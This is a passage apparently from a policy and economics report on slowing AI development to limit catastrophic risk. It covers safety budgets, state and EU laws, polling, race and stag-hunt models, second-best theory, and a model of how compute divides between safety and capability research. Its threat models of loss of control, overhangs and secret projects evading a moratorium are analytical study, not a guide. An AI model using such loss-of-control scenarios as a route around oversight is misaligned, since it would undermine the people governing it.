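CAISI may not get the increase. The same budget request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and Congress is resisting the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NIST $1.1 billion, but its summary has no separate figure for CAISI. The government is running on a stopgap funding measure that expires on December 11, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations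 Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled.

Private money is harder to count. Open Philanthropy, a large donor since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in early 2025 for a single round of technical safety research, nearly four times CAISI's yearly budget. AI companies may well spend more than governments and donors together, but they rarely disclose how much. OpenAI gave the best-known figure in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, 20 percent of its 2023 computing power would be a much smaller share of what it has now.

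It is also unclear which of a company's expenses should count as safety spending. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell.

### What current laws require

The ideal analyses recommended delay as well as spending. Existing laws mostly ask companies for information instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

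California's SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the governor signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is tighter than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

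So both states gave up the rule that could have stopped a release and kept the duties to publish and report.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months, but left the duties on the most capable models in place.

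The US has no mandatory national framework (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). Under a voluntary scheme, companies can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models. A company could spend that time on work it would have done anyway, so early access may not delay a release. The shortest worthwhile wait in Bostrom's table, by comparison, was seven months.

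Delays so far have come from one-off decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards. Scribner also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some development over safety concerns and resumed once they had new safeguards. These cases show that companies and officials will accept some delay when a specific model worries them, but they are weaker evidence that either would accept a rule set in advance for every model.

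### Could Congress pass something stronger?

Congress has many proposals, including a permanent ban on superintelligence. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a more modest bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nine times its 2026 budget, and would override state AI laws. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. If the override covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, supporters of regulation could lose both laws without CAISI ever receiving the extra money.

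The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a stronger law, but perhaps not by much. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the new Congress want what he calls heavy-handed regulation, but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sees this as an opening for lighter rules, though his point about the veto doesn't depend on that preference. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

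President Trump seems unlikely to sign a bill that slows AI. He called the existential threat a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, as CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). A bill to fund CAISI has better odds, since his administration asked for a larger budget.

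### What the public wants, and at what price

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Most respondents in both parties thought it was developing too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall share at 63 percent. Pew's figures include a "not sure" group of 16 percent, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge in concern between February and September.

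In the same AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important government priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. But most also rated economic growth as highly important. Respondents could rate every priority as important, so these answers don't show what voters would do if safety and growth conflicted.

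For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose the better one in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

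Safety had the largest effect, about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (roughly 56 percent of the time against 44). The preference for safety was among the strongest in the US, but in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Respondents in these two countries, which matter most for a halt, did not favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. People with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Many legislators and their advisers belong to this group, which may partly explain why policy lags behind public opinion.

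Neither survey measured willingness to pay. In the experiment, "innovation" was a label with no sum of money attached, and nobody had to give up a raise, a medicine or a cheaper service to get more safety. AP-NORC's respondents could also say AI was moving too fast without giving anything up.

Support can fall sharply when people are told a price. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling describes in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The poll asked about paying for more AI, so its figures can't be applied to a slowdown. Still, a cost of $60 a year was enough to lose more than a third of the supporters, whereas in Jones's calculation, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000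 a person.

Voters might still accept a slowdown more readily than these figures suggest. The main loss would be future growth and inventions, which voters may not miss as they would miss $50 from their bank accounts. A useful survey would describe a specific delay, give its probable cost to a household and vary that cost. Without one, it is hard to know whether the 64 percent would support a delay of a month or of ten years.

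### Why the gap exists

Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good. If Britain lowers the risk, everyone benefits, but British taxpayers bear the whole cost, even though fewer than 1 in 100 of the people protected live in Britain. Each country therefore has a reason to spend too little and hope that others will spend more.

If free-riding were the main cause, the largest countries would pay the most, because they keep the largest share of the benefit. But the UK's testing body, AISI, had about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, in 2025/26, although the US has five times as many people. Shulman and Thornley also calculated that their projects were worth more than they cost even counting only American lives. Free-riding may explain why the world as a whole underspends, but it can't be the main reason the US does so little to protect itself.

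Industry lobbying fits the American case better. A strict rule would impose large costs on a few companies, giving them a strong reason to fight it, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points to several new super PACs (political funds that can spend without limit) set up to help elect candidates who oppose AI regulation. One, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, about nine times CAISI's yearly budget. The industry isn't united, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a July 2026 call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky advances.

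Fear of losing to China is the reason officials give most openly. It is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and the next section looks at when it holds. But it explains resistance to delay much better than it explains low spending. Doubling CAISI's staff would not slow any American company, and NIST even justifies its request for more money by citing the need to beat foreign competitors. The fear also seems stronger in Washington than among voters, who ranked competition with China below every other priority that Ortutay and Sanders list.

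Politicians can ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also tested messages on 1,063 people to see which AI risks were most likely to move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They suggest extinction did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

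The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations. Their result is about which message mobilises people, not which danger people believe in, and around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Campaigners who follow the advice to talk about jobs may also end up with laws about jobs, which would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The threat of extinction has moved the public before. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* and attribute its success to an audience that remembered real bombed cities. A frightening AI accident could affect the public as those memories did.

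Even voters who care about AI have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters also lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

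Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like such an agreement. A company's lawyers might advise against a pact even if its executives wanted one. But the law does not stop a company from pausing alone, and a pause imposed by Congress would not depend on an agreement between companies. Antitrust law can help explain why companies haven't arranged a slowdown themselves, but it does not explain an $11 million testing budget.

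### Is there a shortfall at all?

All these explanations assume that governments ought to do more, but many people think the risk is too small to justify it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Scribner. Growiec and Prettner cite forecasters with strong track records who put the risk at 0.38 percent. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more regulation, acknowledge that experts and the public consider a catastrophe unlikely.

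"Unlikely" could describe even a 5 percent risk, but the forecasters' figure is below the 2.4 percent threshold in the corrected version of Jones's model. Someone who accepts both the figure and the model should conclude that the right amount of extra spending is zero. On this view, governments considered a speculative danger and sensibly declined to spend money on it, rather than being captured by lobbyists or distracted by China.

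How far this argument applies depends on the policy's cost. At $7 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. Leaving aside discounting, a budget of $1 billion a year is worth its cost if each year's money lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2.3 million, which is about one part in 9,000 of the 0.38 percent risk. A sceptic can still reject the budget, but can't do so on the low risk estimate alone and has to argue that $1 billion of research would achieve less than this, as Jones's curve implies.

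A delay that gave up 1 percent of US GDP for a year would cost about $300 billion. To be worthwhile, it would have to remove around 3 percent of the total risk the forecasters estimate, but only about 0.1 percent of the total risk at Hubinger's figure of 10 percent. People who disagree about the danger can therefore reasonably disagree about a long pause, but a larger testing budget is justified even at a fairly low estimate of the risk, provided the money achieves something.

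## When does a partial measure make things worse?

Officials who oppose slowing AI down often argue that a rival would develop advanced AI first. If they are right, a pause could leave the world in more danger than no pause.

An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of those conditions from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. This result is called the theorem of the second best. It implies that a government that achieves nine of the ten parts of an ideal policy may do worse than one that achieves five.

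### A monopolist that pollutes

The usual example is a factory that has no competitors and pollutes a river. A monopolist keeps output low to charge more, so ending the monopoly would normally make people better off. But competition would also raise output, which would increase pollution.

Suppose the price buyers will pay starts at $100 a tonne and falls by $1 with each extra tonne. Making a tonne costs $20 and does $50 of damage to the river. The table shows the gain to society, which is what the product is worth to buyers minus the production costs and the damage. The pollution tax is $50 a tonne.

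| | Output | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 tonnes | $400 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 tonnes | −$800 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 15 tonnes | $338 |
| Competition with the tax | 30 tonnes | $450 |

Subwiki's *Theory of the second best* explains that when one market failure can't be corrected, it may be better to leave another one alone. For example, ending a polluting monopoly is a good idea if the government can tax the pollution, but if it can't, the same reform turns a gain of $400 into a loss of $800.

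The same thing can happen with ordinary taxes. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) works through an example with three goods, which could be bread, rice and potatoes. The government taxes bread at 10 percent and can't remove that tax, while potatoes are untaxed. Abolishing a rice tax of up to 9.6 percent then lowers welfare, because that tax had kept people from switching from bread to rice. If the bread tax is 100 percent, abolishing a rice tax of up to 61 percent lowers welfare.

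Lipsey was replying to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had argued that policymakers should follow the ideal rules when they don't know which way to depart from them. Ng assumed that a step in the wrong direction loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains, so at even odds it is better not to move. Lipsey points out that this is an argument for keeping current policy, which rarely matches the ideal. He also rejects the assumption and concludes that there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo.

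The theorem shows that resembling the ideal policy is not enough to recommend a partial measure against AI risk, but it doesn't show that such measures are usually harmful. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the mathematics beyond markets to the choice of moral and political principles.

### A pause longer than the lead

In a hypothetical race between two AI developers, the leader is six months ahead of its rival. If the leader finishes first without pausing, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. Each month it pauses for safety work lowers this risk by 1 percentage point. The rival is less careful, and the risk is 40 percent if it finishes first. It keeps working at the same speed unless it has agreed to pause too.

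| Plan | Who finishes first | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Leader | 20% |
| Leader pauses alone for six months | Leader, just | 14% |
| Leader pauses alone for nine months | Rival | 40% |
| Both pause for nine months | Leader | 11% |
| Both pause for fifteen months | Leader | 5% |

The best plan is a fifteen-month joint pause with the rival. If the rival refuses, a nine-month solo pause is the worst option in the table, even though it is closer in length to the best plan than a six-month one. Extending the solo pause from six months to nine adds 26 points of risk.

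The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a way to keep some of the intuition that outcomes closer to the ideal are better. If we describe outcomes only by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the closest achievable outcome is plausibly also the best one. Months of pause aren't valuable in themselves. People care about risk here, and by that measure the six-month pause is much closer to the ideal.

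*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the shorter kind of pause "burning a lead" and the longer kind "dropping out of the race". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that a developer that drops out can still publish safety research that everyone can use. In the example, that research would have to lower the rival's risk from 40 percent to below 20 percent for the nine-month pause to be better than no pause, and to below 14 percent for it to be better than the six-month pause.

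The table also assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead. If the lead is instead equally likely to be three, six or nine months, a three-month pause never lets the rival overtake and gives a risk of 17 percent. A six-month pause, which matches the average lead, gives 22.7 percent, which is worse than not pausing. Each extra month of pause lowers the risk by only a percentage point if the leader stays in front, but raises it by more than 20 points if the rival overtakes. The first month is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken during it is below about 5 percent, and by the sixth month the limit is below 4 percent. Good intelligence about the rival could be as valuable as several months of pause.

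The outcome depends just as much on whether the rival would be more dangerous. If its risk were also 20 percent, a nine-month solo pause would achieve nothing but do no harm. There is some reason to expect a rival that overtakes to be less careful, since skipping safety work saves time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may finish first. But a developer deciding whether to pause has a motive to believe its competitors are less careful, and every developer in a race can believe this.

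### How rivals respond

In the example, the rival ignores the leader's pause. Real competitors watch one another, so economists have built models in which each competitor's best choice depends on what the others do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

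Above a critical market size, firms in the model expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but they race anyway. To see how this can be rational, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

- With two firms and a 30 percent risk, each firm has a 35 percent chance of a safe win. Its expected payoff is 35 − 30, or +5.
- With four firms and a 40 percent risk, each has a 15 percent chance of a safe win. Its expected payoff is 15 − 40, or −25.
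- If one of the four drops out and the risk falls to 38 percent, the firm that left can expect −38.

All four firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each is better off staying in the race. In an article from the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda similarly explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The article suggests that this is why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the race. Their behaviour fits an industry above the critical size, but it would also fit executives who each think their own company is the safest.

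In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size, but more dangerous above it. A likely reason is that each firm compares winning now with letting the race continue, and extra resources end the race sooner. If firms expect to gain from AGI, an earlier end makes letting the race continue more attractive, so they have less need to rush and can put more into safety. If they expect to lose from it, an earlier end makes waiting less attractive, so each firm has more reason to try to win now.

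Many proposals to slow AI rely on limits on computing power. Such a limit should lower the risk in a crowded industry, but could raise it in an industry with only a few firms by taking resources away from safety. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A government that adopted only the support could make a crowded race worse.

The model is also a reason to be less pessimistic about acting alone. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. A solo pause is therefore most dangerous when the rival is hurrying for reasons unrelated to the leader.

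These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the race less reckless. All players in that model end up equally active, at a level that depends only on the most reckless of them. Someone who would favor merging AI companies based on one model might not based on the other.

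In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), more precise safety tests can make a premature release either more or less likely, depending on the circumstances. Two firms can each release an AI system now or test it first. When tests are poor and the two systems are similar, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and watch what happens. Precise tests weaken that motive for waiting, but the advantage of being first remains. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system after its release, so it describes product launches better than an irreversible loss of control.

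### Can a pause be in a country's own interest?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. People who think a halt is hopeless often describe it this way. They argue that each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both go slowly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with no risk. Which of the four possible outcomes results depends on the gap between the two states' capabilities, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it.

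| Name in the paper | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat |
| Trust | Each state pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe |

A simplified version shows why it matters so much how bad losing control would be. Suppose that the two states are equally strong, a safe win is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and losing control is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of losing control, so breaking the pause is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. That makes it a mistake if losing control is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser also gets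 a share of the benefits worth 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

But if the other state is already racing, pausing doesn't remove the danger, so in this simplified version a state should race too, however large C is. The outcome is stable if both states pause or both race, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

Carlsmith makes the same point with different numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, you have a reason to rush. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and a better position in the world afterward may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Assuming that the other side will certainly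 rush can cause the race that everyone feared.

Three differences between the models help explain why firms keep racing in one while states can agree to stop in the other. First, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let each firm shift resources from safety to speed a little at a time, while Roussel and colleagues allow states only a full race or a full pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this all-or-nothing choice helps to produce the Trust and Subversion outcomes. Second, one player's decision to stop has less effect when there are more players. If one of two states stops, half the race ends, but if one of ten firms stops, the other nine carry on. Third, a pause by both states removes the danger completely, whereas the firms can only reduce it.

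The two-state model seems to describe the US and China better, but even there the all-or-nothing choice is hard to defend. A government can sign a moratorium, close its largest training projects and let a small group keep improving algorithms in secret. The argument from self-interest is strongest when each side could detect such cheating. Roussel and colleagues accept that a lack of verification could still prevent a moratorium.

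They also point out that governments act on the perceived harm of losing control, and cite surveys and open letters as evidence that this perception is growing. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters.) But leaders' perceptions matter most, and President Trump has called the existential threat a hoax. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would race whatever its rival did. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, even officials who do believe in it might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

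Timing could also decide whether restraint is stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose systems become dangerous once they are more capable than current safety methods can handle. Evenly matched firms both pause if they are slightly past that point, but race if they are far past it, probably because a pause then has to last much longer before it makes anyone safe, while each further advance adds less danger than the last. If so, an agreement that governments could sustain today might fail in a few years, even between the same parties.

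### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith supports slowing AI when safety requires it, but names several ways in which this could do more harm than good.

The risk that worries him most is that international restraint could concentrate power. Inside one country, a regulator can approve or forbid AI development without building any AI, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them. Between rival countries, no neutral body can easily do this job. To show that its next model was safe, the US might have to reveal secrets to inspectors who could pass them to China. The ways around this are to merge the national projects or let one dominant country enforce the rules on everyone else. Either could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

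Carlsmith replies that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power in a company or a government, and that a slowdown would give societies more time to build checks against it. An agreement could divide oversight between independent bodies and expire unless its members renewed it. Domestic rules and solo pauses carry much less risk of concentrating power. He still counts concentrated power among his main concerns, and this risk seems a good reason to prefer a treaty that only limits AI development over one that also creates a joint project.

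Restraint could also help authoritarian countries gain on democracies, either because democracies regulate themselves more strictly or because rivals use an international pause to catch up. An agreement could in principle stop everyone's progress, but limiting chips is easier than preventing research into more efficient algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

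Those figures limit how much of a lead a pause can safely use up. They could be too pessimistic, since research might slow down during a pause, or too optimistic if AI systems speed research up. Carlsmith expects that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and thinks these would be the most valuable years for safety research. But he also considers permanent authoritarian rule a real danger, and thinks people who want a slowdown have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off.

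A badly designed measure could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. If a government stopped a popular product and no danger became visible, voters might conclude that the warnings had been false, even if the measure had prevented the harm. Tying restrictions to evidence is probably the best protection, because voters can more easily accept a restriction if they know what would end it. Carlsmith favours rules that apply again at each new level of capability, state what a developer must show before moving on, and allow harmless uses in the meantime.

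Campaigns can do damage even before a law passes. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* argues that developers might speed up to get ahead of a proposed worldwide ban, and that a ban on publishing AI research would also hinder safety research. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to speed up by enforcing a limit soon after announcing it.

Finally, progress could build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends, which people in the field call an overhang. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the same chips would be eight times as effective by the end of a two-year pause on large training runs. Society would then have a few months to adapt to changes that might otherwise have been spread over two years.

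A reply in the online discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts that pausing and then removing every limit at once would be dangerous, but objects that nobody proposes this and that governments could raise the limits in steps. That is a good answer if the pause ends as planned, but a treaty can collapse because a new president withdraws, and then the limits disappear at once. Even so, an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the sudden jump in capabilities adds more danger than two years of safety research removed.

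Even during a pause that avoids all these problems, people will keep dying from other causes. Bostrom counted these deaths, but Carlsmith's estimate is lower. He assumes that 0.75 percent of people die each year (about 60 million out of 8 billion) instead of 2.5 percent. The lower figure is better for a delay of a few years because it reflects how many people die now. He concludes that, to be worthwhile, a delay must lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the aim is to protect humanity's future or the people alive today.

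### A test for partial measures

A weak measure leaves the risk almost where it was, while a harmful one raises it. To tell them apart, a policymaker should compare the measure with doing nothing, and ask what the people it doesn't bind will do. For measures that slow some developers but not others, three estimates are enough for a rough answer:

- *g*, the fall in risk if the order in which developers finish stays the same
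- *h*, the rise in risk if a more dangerous developer finishes first instead
- *q*, the chance that the measure causes this switch

The measure lowers expected risk if (1 − q) × g is greater than q × h, that is, if q is below g / (g + h).

The lawmaker's licensing rule would cut the risk from 20 percent to 16, so g is 4 points. If the rule let a rival with a 40 percent risk win the race, h would be 20 points. The rule is then worth having if the chance of this is below 4 in 24, or about 17 percent. The reporting duty lowers the risk by only half a point, so its limit is about 2.4 percent. Weak measures have less room for error, but filing reports takes so little time that it would hardly ever change who finishes first, so the reporting duty is almost certainly harmless. In the example of the nine-month solo pause, the switch is certain, so no benefit from the extra safety work could justify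 the pause.

The estimates will be rough, but some features of a measure are clear warning signs. A voluntary pause binds only the developers that join, probably the most careful ones, so q and h may both be high. A national law binds careless companies as well as careful ones, but not foreign rivals. Effects that don't depend on who wins need a separate check. Examples are concentrated power, an overhang, or a limit on computing power that takes resources from safety.

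Adding a single condition can sometimes make a harmful measure useful. Suppose the leader in the example announces a nine-month pause but will resume work if its lead falls to one month. If it can measure its lead accurately, it ends the pause after five months, and the risk is 15 percent instead of 40. This option to resume early is the counterpart of building the ability to slow down later, and both depend on knowing how far behind the rival is. Models of a single developer with a deadline can help to answer the separate question of how the leader should use those five months.

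## How much risk can a limited budget of compute and time remove?

A developer with a five-month lead over its rivals can use that lead to pause improvements to its models now or wait until they are more dangerous. It can give the chips freed by the pause to safety researchers or to customers. A regulator writing rules for the developer faces the same choices, and is limited by how much lost service customers will tolerate and how long the developer can pause before a rival overtakes it.

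Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this as constrained optimisation, which means finding the best value of one quantity while keeping others within limits:

minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to
lost customer services ≤ B and delay ≤ L

B is the service budget, the most that customers may lose compared with development at full speed. L is the deadline, the maximum number of months that any new level of capability may be delayed. This limit applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any point.

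A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), uses the same model of a single developer. It keeps the deadline and adds a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard in every month. The hazard is the probability per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

### How the model works

The developer's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of it for capability research (which produces stronger models), 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

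Capability, F, starts at 0, when AI can do all of the software engineering in AI research. It ends at 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In between it grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability gain taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

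Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and σ is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later models. At the usual 5 percent share, the bracket equals 1. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because developers learn from the models they already run. The other half has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

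Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the time-based risk of running a model, and the second is the step-based risk of building a stronger one. Safety knowledge (S) reduces both, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Adding up the hazard over every month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

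P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the danger in later months matters only if the earlier months passed safely.

Most of the key inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In that example, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. Strict regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent, and a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

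The example doesn't include a figure for safety productivity, so Gan infers one. He treats the strict regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk to 40 percent. He gets a σ of 0.086, which means that each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months reduce an H of 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a risk of 40 percent.

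### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

Suppose a regulator promises that the combined hazard from three leading developers will never exceed 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. A short calculation shows when the regulator cannot keep both promises.

1. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within one month is 94 percent.
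2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months.
4. It has 30 months: the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. If safety research were less productive, the 17.2 months would grow in proportion. They would exceed 30 once productivity fell below 17.2 / 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

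Below 0.57, no rule for dividing the compute can meet both promises, so the regulator would have to accept a higher ceiling or a longer delay. Passing the test doesn't prove that the promises are achievable, because the calculation sets aside no compute for developing the final model and leaves out the step-based risk of building it.

A shorter lead makes the test harder to pass. A developer with five months to spare has 23 months in total, so productivity must be at least 0.75 of the fitted value.

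### Learning first and developing later

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is productive enough. For the first year, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its models. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then run its original research programme at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven-eighths go to safety research until the final model is finished, and everything arrives exactly 12 months late.

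This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, it is an open question whether another plan would work. With a five-month lead, the same formula gives a minimum productivity of about 0.97 times the fitted value, so the plan would only just succeed at the fitted value.

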